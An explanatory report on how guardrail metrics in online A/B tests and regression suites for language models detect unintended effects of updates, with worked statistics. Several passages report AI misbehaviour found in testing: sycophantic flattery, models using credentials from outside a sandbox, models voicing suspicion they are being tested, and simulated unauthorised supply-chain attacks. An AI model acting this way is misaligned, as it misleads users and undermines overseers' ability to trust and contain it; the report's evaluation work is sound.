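# How well guardrail metrics and regression suites catch the off-target effects of model updates

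## What are the two methods, and what counts as an off-target effect?

Guardrail metrics and regression suites are two ways to check whether an update to a computer system has changed something its developers did not intend to change. Guardrail metrics are used in online experiments, in which a company shows the update to some of its users and compares their behavior with that of other users. Search engines, social feeds and recommendation systems depend on such experiments. A regression suite is a set of tests that developers run on a new version before release. These suites are the main check on new versions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

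An off-target effect is any change in behaviour, harmful or not, that an update causes outside its purpose. A regression is a change for the worse between the old version and the new one, whether on target or off. The word comes from software testing, as *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) notes, and is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.

This report uses two imaginary updates as examples throughout. In the first, a search engine's engineers build a new ranking model, which decides the order of results, in the hope that people will find what they want sooner. In the second, a company gives its chatbot extra training to make it friendlier. Both kinds of update are common. Google launched 4,781 changes to its search engine in 2023, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major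 updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model was launched in ChatGPT. The GPT-5.1 update of November 2025 also gave ChatGPT a more conversational tone, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025).

### Experiments on users

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to the old version (the control) or the new one (the treatment) and compares what they do. Each person usually keeps the same version across visits. Because assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the update. The search company might first try its new ranking model on a very small group. Google usually starts with 0.1% of people, then checks a long list of measurements, such as what people clicked, how many searches they made, how often they gave up, and how long they took to choose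 a result.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. It reports that those with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

With so many measurements, a team needs to decide beforehand which of them counts as success. The overall evaluation criterion, or OEC, is the metric, or weighted set of metrics, that the team wants the update to improve. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, the standard handbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, suggests that a search engine's OEC might combine sessions per user, the share of sessions that succeed and advertising revenue. An OEC has to be measurable within the experiment and plausibly drive what the company wants in the long run, and these two demands conflict.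 Sigerson and colleagues consider the standard problem of predicting how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later, using seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. They add that tweaks to a chatbot's model may pose a similar problem.

A guardrail metric is one that an update is not expected to improve but must not worsen by more than a set margin. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* gives page load time, crash rate and abandonment rate as examples. If the new ranking model finds better pages but takes half a second longer, the OEC may rise while load time gets worse, and someone has to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Some teams leave less room for judgment. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that proposes, codes and tests changes to the recommender, and rejects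 any change that breaches a guardrail, even if the A/B test result is otherwise good.

Guardrails are most useful against side effects when teams use the same ones for every launch. An engineer who works on ranking will think of ranking metrics. Microsoft therefore advises teams to compute a core set of metrics, including guardrails, in every experiment on a product, whatever feature it tests.

### Tests on the model

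The friendlier chatbot's developers do not write its behaviour down anywhere. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, from which a computer works out each reply. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a huge body of text (pre-training). All later training is called post-training, and it shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI describes two stages of post-training. Developers first fine-tune the model on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which they give the model a prompt, have it produce several replies, rate each reply using several reward signals, and adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. To make the chatbot friendlier, its developers might add a signal for warmth or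 increase the influence of an existing one.

The basic tool for testing a new model is the evaluation, or "eval", which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as giving an AI an input and applying grading logic to its output. A regression suite is a fixed collection of capability and safety tests that developers run on every new version, comparing the results with the previous version's. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for tasks the old system already handled almost perfectly, so any fall in the score means something has broken. The wider sense suits whole models better, because many of the tests developers care about are ones that no model passes every time. Some tests are launch-blocking, which means that failing them stops the release, while developers only record the results of the rest.

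A suite's average score can hide regressions. Suppose the old chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the friendlier one answers 84. The new version may have correctly answered ten of the 20 questions the old one got wrong, but failed six of the 80 the old one got right. Anyone who relied on one of those six answers is worse off, despite the higher score. Researchers call each of these failures a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right, which here is 6/80, or 7.5%.

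The main difference between the methods is that an A/B test records what users do, while a regression suite records what the model does. Suppose a man tells the friendlier chatbot that he has stopped taking a medicine because he feels fine, and the chatbot wrongly congratulates him. He presses the thumbs-up button and comes back the next day, so the A/B test records a good conversation. A regression suite would also miss the error unless it included a test in which a user proudly reports a bad decision. But a suite can catch errors that no user would notice, using tests with known right answers.

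Both industries use both methods, but they differ in which one they rely on more. Google pays raters to judge search results, which is closer to testing the system than to watching its users. In 2023 it ran 719,326 of these search quality tests and 16,871 experiments on live traffic. OpenAI gives a promising new model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

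### Measured, traceable and silent effects

Whether either method catches an off-target effect depends on how the effect relates to what someone has chosen to measure. There are three possibilities.

The simplest is a *measured* effect, on a behaviour that has its own metric or test. The slower ranking model is one example, because load time is on the list. Flattery is another if the developer tests for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery when it made GPT-5 sound warmer. OpenAI had reason to check because in April 2025 it had released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered and agreed with users at the expense of their interests, and none of the launch tests had tracked sycophancy.

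An off-target effect is *traceable* if it falls on a behaviour that nobody measures but also moves a metric that somebody tracks. Kohavi and colleagues describe an alert at Microsoft's search engine Bing that goes off when an experiment earns too much money. The cause is usually a serious bug, such as a page on which only the advertisements have loaded. Bing can catch that bug through the rise in revenue, without a metric for blank pages. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini chatbot model after less than a week. The update was supposed to improve the length of replies, but automated monitoring had picked up a rise in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In such cases the change in the metric is only a symptom, so people still have to look for the cause, and they may find that nothing is wrong. In 2012 a new layout for advertisement headlines set off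 the Bing alert, but it turned out to have truly raised revenue by 12%, with no significant harm to the main measures of user experience.

That leaves the *silent* effect, on a behaviour that nobody measures and that moves nothing anybody does measure. Imagine that the new ranking model puts slightly worse pages first when people look up rare diseases. They click, read, feel informed and leave. Or imagine that the friendlier chatbot has become a little readier to praise a hopeless business plan, while its test scores and its users' habits stay exactly as they were. This is the hard case. Both methods reach a verdict by comparing numbers from a list, and on every number in the list a silent effect looks the same as no effect at all. More users or more test runs would not help, because they only make the existing numbers more precise. (In practice the border with traceable effects is blurred.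 A quantity may move by so little that nobody can tell the movement from noise.)

Whether an off-target effect is silent or measured depends on which tests are in the developer's suite. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes an experiment that made five language models warmer, much as the imaginary company does with its chatbot, but by fine-tuning on warmly worded example replies instead of reinforcement learning. The warm models did about as well as the originals on common benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, except for one small model that lost 8.6 percentage points on the knowledge test. On four other sets of questions, about medicine, trivia, popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage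 points on average. The gap was 11 points when the question included a mistaken belief of the user's. A developer who ran only the three common benchmarks would have seen almost no change and shipped the model, though adding the other questions would have revealed a large effect.

### Why a ranker and a language model go wrong differently

A ranking model puts existing items in order. It can move a page containing a false claim about a medicine to the top, but it cannot make up the claim. Apart from the order itself, its side effects therefore come mainly from how people respond to that order.

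Some of those people are users, who see different pages and change their habits, and others are colleagues on other teams. A better search function, for example, may draw listeners away from a music service's home page. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* gives a case like this as a reason to track other parts of the product, since the change may only shift activity from one place to another. The risk grows with the number of teams. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the home screen of Spotify's mobile app, under shared guardrails that no team could leave out by accident.

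The people who make the content are harder to observe. They study what the ranking rewards and supply more of it, which is how search engine optimisation became an industry. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, recall that in 2018 the head of the media company BuzzFeed complained that an update to Facebook's main feed had begun to boost junk and divisive content. In their mathematical model of competition between creators, a lot of randomness in the recommendations favours content with broad appeal, while a little favours specialists. They argue that A/B tests measure creators' responses badly because a company cannot easily sort creators into separate treatment groups, and because creators take time to adapt. In a three-week platform trial reported in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content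 Creators* (2024), the number of active creators rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest. The paper suggests that three weeks may have been too short for most of them to respond.

A chatbot affects people too, but side effects can also arise inside the model. The same weights produce its small talk, medical advice and computer code, so when reinforcement learning adjusts them to make one sort of reply warmer, other sorts can change as well. Sometimes the connection is easy to guess afterwards, as with warmth and a reluctance to contradict, but it can also be obscure. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that training on documents can link two behaviours so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other, even though a test before that fine-tuning would have found little sign of it. The extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which training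 on a narrow, flawed task such as writing insecure code leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

This makes choosing what to measure a different problem for each product. The search company can name the parties a new ranking model might affect, and many of them will complain because, like the home page team, they watch their own traffic. The developer of the friendlier chatbot would have to think of every subject people ask it about, and no team is watching the traffic on rare diseases or bad business plans.

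## How does an A/B test with guardrail metrics decide whether a ranking change ships?

Once the search company has chosen its metrics, it randomly assigns users to the old or new ranking model, checks that the two groups are the right size, computes the metrics and applies a decision rule. It must write that rule before it sees the results. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, warns that a team that decides what counts as a regression only after seeing the results will explain every regression away.

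### Assigning users and checking the groups

An A/B test usually assigns users to groups with a hash function, which turns each user's identifier and a fixed seed into an apparently random number. The same identifier always gives the same number, so a returning user sees the same version. On the web the identifier is often a cookie, and Microsoft warns that people who clear their cookies may switch groups on their next visit, which makes long experiments hard to interpret. Chance can also make one group more active than the other before the experiment begins. To correct for this, Microsoft tries a couple of hundred seeds on past data and keeps one that gives closely matched groups.

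Testing on more users makes smaller effects detectable, but it also harms more people if the new model is bad. Microsoft therefore starts small, for instance with 1% of traffic, then 5%, then 10%, and recomputes the metrics at each stage. Severe harm shows up while few people are exposed to it, though subtler harm is detectable only once the groups are large.

Before anyone sees the results, the experimentation system checks the sample ratio, which compares the number of users recorded in each group. If the company splits a million users equally, each group should have close to 500,000. A chi-square test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if assignment and recording worked properly. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* sets the threshold for failure at a probability below 0.0005. Even a split of 501,800 to 498,200 would fail. About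 6% of Microsoft's A/B tests fail this check.

A failed check often means that the missing users are the ones the change affected most. When a team at Microsoft's news site MSN increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, engagement appeared to fall. Some people had used the longer carousel so heavily that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. After the team fixed the filter, the data showed that engagement had risen.

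### Four classes of metric

Most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment but base the decision on only a handful, according to *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017). The metrics fall into four classes by purpose. Data quality metrics, such as the sample ratio, show whether the team can trust the experiment. The next two classes are overall evaluation criterion (OEC) metrics and guardrail metrics. A small loss on a guardrail is normal, since almost any new feature makes a page load slightly more slowly. Local feature and diagnostic metrics, such as clicks on one part of a page, help explain why the OEC did or didn't change.

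Microsoft computes a core set of metrics for every experiment to catch effects that the team did not foresee. For example, a team at Skype tried a new way of delivering notifications to its iPhone app. It expected some effect on messaging and none on calls, but several call metrics changed significantly. They changed because the new notifications kept the app awake a few seconds longer, which gave it time to send usage records that it would otherwise have lost. If the team had looked only at messaging metrics, it might never have learned that many of its metrics were biased.

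A change in a guardrail metric still needs explaining. When MSN changed one line of code to open links in a new browser tab, the average load time of its home page rose by 8.32%. Before the change, people returned to the home page with the back button, and those reloads were fast because the browser had stored the page. Afterward, the home page stayed open in its own tab, so the average no longer included those fast reloads. The number of page loads had fallen by 7.8%, which pointed to this explanation, but an engineer who saw only the guardrail metric might have abandoned a harmless change.

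### Testing one guardrail

Suppose that the search company uses the number of image searches per user as a guardrail, in case better web results draw people away from its image search. It decides that it could tolerate a fall of just under 1%. That figure is the margin, Δ. Let δ be the true percentage difference between the new version and the old, so that a negative δ means fewer image searches. A non-inferiority test compares two hypotheses:

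- H₀: δ ≤ −Δ (the new version is worse by the margin or more)
- H₁: δ > −Δ (any loss is smaller than the margin)

An ordinary test assumes that the change makes no difference, but a non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise, as Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019) explains. The team estimates δ, the difference between the new version and the old one, and calculates a confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data). The change passes the guardrail only if the whole interval lies above −Δ, where Δ is the largest acceptable loss. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the same test for choosing between predictive models when the candidate is cheaper or simpler than the existing model and only has to predict about as well.

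Suppose an experiment with 2 million users in each group finds 0.2% fewer image searches in the group with the new ranking model. Some people search for images constantly and many never do, so assume the standard deviation is three times the average. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is then 0.3%. If the company accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a change that is exactly at the margin, the lower end of the confidence interval is −0.2 − 1.645 × 0.3, or about −0.69%. This is above the −1% margin, so the new model passes.

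Many teams use an easier rule and check only for significant harm. The table applies both rules to experiments of three sizes that all showed the same 0.2% fall. It uses 90% intervals, which leave a 5% chance of error at each end.

| Users in each group | Standard error | Confidence interval | Significant harm? | Non-inferior, with a 1% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.95% | −1.76% to +1.36% | No | Not shown |
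| 2 million | 0.30% | −0.69% to +0.29% | No | Yes |
| 50 million | 0.06% | −0.30% to −0.10% | Yes | Yes |

The smallest experiment finds no significant harm, but an experiment of that size would miss a real 1% drop in image searches 72% of the time. The largest experiment has the opposite problem, because it can detect a loss that the company had already decided to accept.

*Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, makes both complaints about what it calls neutral launches, changes that should leave the metrics where they were, such as moving code to a new system. It reports that most experimentation platforms still approve such a launch if the confidence interval contains zero.

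Dmitriev and colleagues describe a case of the first problem. An MSN experiment found a 0.5% rise in page views per user, which was not statistically significant. A change of that size matters to a business like MSN, but the confidence interval extended about 5% in each direction. At 80% statistical power, the level they recommend for OEC and guardrail metrics, the experiment could detect only changes of 7.8% or more. The team therefore could not conclude that page views had stayed the same.

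Alcain and colleagues say teams avoid the non-inferiority test, despite its advantages, because its small margins require large experiments. The loss a team can tolerate is usually much smaller than the gain it hopes for on its success metrics, and halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of users needed. As a compromise, they propose using the expected loss, which is the probability that the change is harmful multiplied by the average size of the harm if it is. For the three experiments in the table, their formula gives expected losses of about 0.49%, 0.25% and 0.20%. A noisy experiment therefore scores worse than a precise one with the same estimate, whereas under the zero rule it scores better.

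On 17 past experiments at Meta, a rule that blocked any launch with an expected loss above 1% matched the decisions of an expert committee, which had approved 14 and blocked three. This is thin evidence, because the team chose the threshold to fit those same decisions, and a simpler rule based only on the probability of harm matched them just as well.

Spotify warns that if teams set the non-inferiority margin too loose, every experiment passes, including harmful ones. If they set it too tight, most experiments fail and product teams start pressing to remove the guardrail. Spotify advises newcomers to begin by testing for significant harm, which requires no margin, and to move on to non-inferiority tests once they know how to interpret guardrail results.

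### Combining the metrics into one decision

A launch usually has several guardrails and sometimes several measures of success, so the company also needs a rule for combining them. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify uses. A change ships only if it meets all four conditions:

1. At least one success metric is significantly better.
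2. Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior.
3. No success, guardrail or deterioration metric is significantly worse.
4. No quality test, such as the sample ratio check, finds a significant fault in the experiment.

A deterioration metric is one that Spotify tests only for significant harm, without a margin. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more music. Minutes of music are the success metric, minutes of podcasts are a guardrail in case music grows at the expense of podcasts, and the share of users whose app crashes is a deterioration metric.

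The largest experiment in the table would fail under this rule. Image searches were non-inferior, which satisfies the second condition, but also significantly worse, which breaches the third. Schultzberg and colleagues defend using both conditions as protection against teams that set their margins too wide. That is reasonable, but it means a platform with very many users may block a change over a loss it had declared tolerable.

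The rule must also specify when to decide. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a two-week test of a ranking algorithm at Bing in which the main success metric had already improved significantly after one week. With a standard test, the team could not stop there, because every extra look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. But a company also needs to be able to stop a harmful experiment quickly. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) reports that Spotify mostly uses group sequential tests, which allow repeated looks by dividing the permitted risk of a false positive among them.

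### Why more guardrails need more power

People who test many metrics at once usually make each test stricter, because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. This is right for success metrics. If improvement on either of two metrics is enough to ship, a useless change has two chances to pass by luck, so the company should halve the error rate for each test from 5% to 2.5%.

Guardrails need no such correction. Suppose the new ranking model really cuts image searches by 1%. It has at most a 5% chance of passing that guardrail, and since it must pass all the others too, adding guardrails can only reduce its chance of shipping. In Schultzberg's example, an experiment has two success metrics and ten guardrails. Dividing 5% by all 12 would require each success metric to be significant at about 0.4% instead of 2.5%, which is stricter than the company intended and would make real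 improvements harder to detect.

Adding guardrails increases the chance of blocking a good change. Suppose each guardrail has 80% power, which for a non-inferiority test means an 80% chance of passing a completely harmless change. If the guardrails are independent, such a change passes all G of them with probability 0.8^G, which is about 33% for five guardrails and 11% for ten.

Guardrail metrics in real experiments are usually correlated, which makes a harmless change more likely to pass all of them. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated experiments with five success metrics and five guardrails, 100,000 times for each setting. Without a power correction, a harmless change passed all five guardrails about 33% of the time when they were independent and 77% of the time when they were almost perfectly correlated.

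Their remedy is to design every test for higher power. Let β be the acceptable chance of holding back a good change, typically 20%. For a rule with only the first two conditions, each success and guardrail test needs a power of

1 − β / (G + 1).

The extra 1 is for the success metrics, which together count once because only one of them has to improve. Each test needs 96.7% power with five guardrails and 98.2% with ten.

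The third and fourth conditions add a few more ways to stop a good change by accident. If α₋ is the total false-alarm rate that the company allows for the deterioration and quality tests together, the permitted chance of a miss on each success or guardrail test becomes

(β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1)).

This works only if α₋ is smaller than β. According to *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, Spotify's blog post about the paper, the difference from the simpler formula is negligible at an α₋ of 1%. In the simulations where all the metrics were independent, the correction (with a small refinement) raised the share of good changes that met all four conditions from 32% to 86%. This exceeds the intended 80% because the formula allows for the worst case.

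In the non-inferiority tests, the extra power helps harmless changes pass, because a harmful change fails by default. Spotify's glossary instead describes it as power to detect regressions on each guardrail. The larger sample does help detect harm under the third condition, where the company needs positive evidence that something got worse.

### Airbnb's escalation system

Not every company lets a formula have the last word. The home-rental company Airbnb built a system to catch changes that help one team's metrics while hurting another's, and it refers doubtful cases to people. InfoQ's *Airbnb*, which summarises an article by two Airbnb employees, describes three guardrails:

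- The impact guardrail flags an experiment if a metric falls by more than a threshold, t.
- The power guardrail requires the standard error to be below a set fraction of t, for example 0.8t, so that a team cannot pass by running a tiny experiment.
- The "stat sig negative" guardrail flags any statistically significant fall, however small, in especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

If t is 1%, the smallest experiment in the table would fail the power guardrail, and the middle one would pass all three guardrails. The largest would also pass all three, unless image searches were a sensitive metric.

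These requirements are looser than a non-inferiority test. At a standard error of 0.8t, a change that lowers a metric by exactly t has only a 50% chance of tripping the impact guardrail, while a harmless change trips it about 11% of the time. A change that lowers the metric by 2t trips it 89% of the time. Airbnb can also raise t for experiments that cover a smaller share of its users, so that they finish in about the same time as larger ones, but larger losses can then get past the guardrail.

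Airbnb's guardrail system flags about 25 experiments a month, and the company stops about five of them after review. Some of the other 20 may be false alarms, and others may be real losses that the teams decided to accept. These figures leave out harmful changes that the system didn't flag, so they can't be used to calculate what share of harmful changes it catches.

Rydberg says that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrails detect regressions. That figure looks far more impressive than Airbnb's five a month, but it is harder to interpret because it includes changes that only failed to improve their target metric. In each of Airbnb's cases, a guardrail prompted the review.

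Even mostly automated systems commonly refer some decisions to people. Kuaishou's system, described in *AgentX*, automatically blocks a change only when a metric deteriorates severely, and it sends moderate breaches to human reviewers. Each part of the business, such as live streaming or advertising, has its own thresholds, and a small set of stability metrics applies to all of them.

### What each guardrail costs

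To see what a longer list costs, consider the number of users that the search company needs. For a non-inferiority test on a harmless change, the standard formula is

n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²,

where n is the number of users in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the metric, and the two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates α and β. For image searches, with a 1% margin and 80% power, n is about 1.1 million. If the company has five guardrails, the corrected power raises that to about 2.2 million, and with ten it is about 2.5 million.

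The first few guardrails therefore add more to the required sample size than the later ones if all of them are equally easy to measure. In practice, guardrails always differ in how hard they are to measure. The experiment has to be large enough for the noisiest metric with the tightest margin, so a single guardrail can add more than all the rest together. If the company halved the margin on image searches to 0.5%, it would need about 10 million users in each group for ten guardrails.

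For a company without that many users, running the experiment for longer helps less than one would expect, because the confidence interval for many metrics that count things, such as clicks per user, does not shrink over time, according to Dmitriev and colleagues. A better way to reduce the number of users needed is to remove some of the noise using data on each person's behaviour before the experiment. Rydberg says this can halve the number.

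Teams compete for the same users when they run experiments. Despite its size, Spotify struggles to fit in all the experiments its teams would like to run. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that about 64% of the company's experiments are informative, with teams ranging from 16% to 76%. The company counts a neutral result as informative only if every metric had enough power, so each added metric makes the standard harder to meet. Many of the neutral experiments that missed it had enough power for several of their metrics but not for all.

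Schultzberg and colleagues observe that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail if it would need too many users. If the team still considers the metric when deciding whether to ship, it takes the same risk without controlling it. Spotify compromises by testing a few important business metrics for deterioration in every experiment. These tests don't require a margin or extra users, but only major regressions are likely to show up.

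Even these less demanding tests get weaker as the list of metrics grows, because they share a fixed allowance for false alarms. If the allowance is 5%, each test must reach a significance level of 0.36% when there are 14 tests and 0.025% when there are 200, so a fall has to be much larger with the longer list before it counts as significant.

A company can therefore guard only a few things well. Sessions per user and load time will be among them. A guardrail on searches about rare diseases would need more traffic than almost any other, because few users make such searches and the rest add only noise.

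## How does a regression suite decide whether a fine-tuned model ships?

A regression suite doesn't need user traffic. If the developers of the friendlier chatbot worry about its advice on rare diseases, they can write 1,000 questions on the subject and test both versions the same day, even though hardly any user will ever ask one. A suite can therefore cover far more subjects than a list of guardrails. The hard parts are grading the replies and deciding what to do when a few scores fall, which nearly always happens.

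### What a suite contains

Large developers describe their tests in a system card, a report they publish with each new model. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and another for Mythos 5.2 in November.

The most familiar tests measure capability. In one of Anthropic's, a model tries to rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards turned off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The same skill helps people who repair software and people who break into it, so a higher score is both a sign of improvement and a reason to consider stronger safeguards.

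Refusal tests measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. If these are the only tests, a model can score well by refusing every request. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, relays the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm, which would score well but fail people in a crisis. Anthropic therefore recommends also measuring over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. It also recommends testing long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth.

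To test honesty, developers can compare a model's account of its actions with a record of them. To test sycophancy, they can check whether the model's answer to a question changes when the user states a mistaken belief. Ibrahim and colleagues tested for sycophancy this way in models they had fine-tuned to be warmer.

Newer tests cover agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment). Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

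Developers also use red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave by any means they can think of. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how Google DeepMind combines automated safety tests with attacks by specialist teams. Outsiders also take part. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (an independent evaluation group) and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Red teamers can find faults that nobody listed in advance, but they tend to attack each version differently, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is worse than the old one.

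### Which results stop a release

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that such tests inform decisions about whether a model is ready, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should focus on. People make these decisions after looking at the scores, with much more discretion than Spotify's four conditions allow.

Some tests do block a model that fails them. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, describes an evaluation of alignment (whether a model does what people intend) that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. An agent can do damage inside the company that built it, so a check just before the public launch would come too late.

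Tests of dangerous capabilities more often lead to delay and extra protection. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level, but by then the company had stronger protections in place and did not withdraw the model.

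Developers also record results that do not stop a release. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2. Anthropic said this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, but released both. A model can also be released despite a worse score on a serious test. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

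The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on dangerous capabilities and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions turn out well, but wants to know what biology score would have changed the decision. That is a fair request, and Rydberg's warning against defining a regression only after seeing the results applies here too. But a rule that blocked every release with a significant fall on any test would be unworkable for a statistical reason.

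### Comparing the two versions

Suppose the developers put the same 1,000 questions to the old chatbot and the friendlier one, with the same settings, and a grader marks every reply right or wrong. On most questions the two versions get the same mark, and those questions say nothing about which version is better. Only the changed verdicts matter. Let W be the number of questions that the new version wins (the old one was wrong and the new one is right) and L the number that it loses. With n questions, the change in the score is

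(W − L) / n,

and its standard error, if the change is small, is about

√(W + L) / n.

If 10% of verdicts change, W + L is 100, and the standard error is 10/1,000, or one percentage point. If the developers had given each version a different set of 1,000 questions, and both had answered about 80% correctly, the standard error would have been 1.8 points. They would have needed more than three times as many questions per version to match the precision of comparing replies to the same questions.

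In the earlier example, the friendlier chatbot's rise from 80 to 84 out of 100 could easily be luck. The chatbot won ten questions and lost six, so the same formula gives a standard error of four points, the same size as the improvement.

Some test results change even without an update, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Developers can find out how often this happens by running the suite twice on the old version. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise.

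With 1,000 questions and a standard error of one point, a drop is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.6 points. The test will therefore miss a real drop of two points 36% of the time and a real drop of one point 74% of the time. It becomes dependable only when the real drop is about three points. A developer who wanted to use the non-inferiority test to show that any drop was smaller than one point would need about 6,200 questions to give a harmless update an 80% chance of passing. With 1,000 questions, a harmless update would have a 26% chance of passing.

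In the sandbox results, Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a difference of three or four cases out of 1,800, well within the noise. The drop from Mythos 5.1's 21% is more than 300 cases, which can't be luck.

Suppose the suite has 50 independent tests and the update has changed nothing. Each test has a 95% chance of passing, so the chance that all 50 pass is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The other 92% of the time, at least one test raises a false alarm. The table compares three ways of handling these false alarms, for tests of 1,000 questions on which 10% of verdicts change.

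| Rule for flagging a fall | At least one false alarm in 50 tests | Catches a 1-point drop | Catches a 2-point drop | Catches a 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant at 5% | 92% | 26% | 64% | 91% |
| Significant at 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 14% | 46% |
| Significant at 5%, then again on 1,000 new questions | 12% | 7% | 41% | 83% |

The stricter threshold removes most false alarms, but it also misses more than half of three-point drops. Confirming each alarm on new questions works much better and takes little extra testing, since an update that has changed nothing will set off only two or three of the 50 tests on average. Repeating the old questions would average out the randomness in the replies, but it wouldn't correct for a set of questions that happened to suit the old version.

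Tests in a real suite overlap, so their false alarms tend to occur together and the chance of at least one is lower than 92%. It is still high enough that someone has to review the flagged results and decide which to believe, and a team eager to launch will be tempted to dismiss a real regression as noise.

### When the grader is wrong

These calculations assume that the grader is right. A program can check the answer to a mathematics question, but deciding whether a reply about self-harm was safe takes judgment. A suite produces too many replies for people to read, so developers commonly use another language model to grade them.

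A grader that errs at the same rates on both versions of a model makes a real change look smaller. If it marks 10% of good replies as bad and 10% of bad replies as good, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a three-point drop looks like a drop of 2.4 points. The problem is more serious when the update changes how often the grader errs, because the suite can then show a regression that didn't happen or miss one that did.

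Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found this in an experiment on four small open Llama and Qwen models (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). They fine-tuned each model on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics problems and multiple-choice science questions. They measured how well the models had learned the task on the four datasets with checkable answers. They also gave every model 1,840 unsafe prompts from four safety benchmarks and used Llama Guard, an automated grader, to judge whether the replies were harmful.

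Llama Guard classified 6.8% of Qwen-3-8B's replies as harmful before fine-tuning, and 35.8% of the most accurate version's replies after training on the multiple-choice school science questions. For the smaller Qwen-3-4B, the figure rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. These scores alone don't show that the training made the models dangerous. When the researchers read the replies, they found that models trained on short answers often gave them to everything, including the safety prompts, and that Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe. For example, a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions answered a request for help destroying evidence of a murder with "FALSE", which Llama Guard marked as unsafe.

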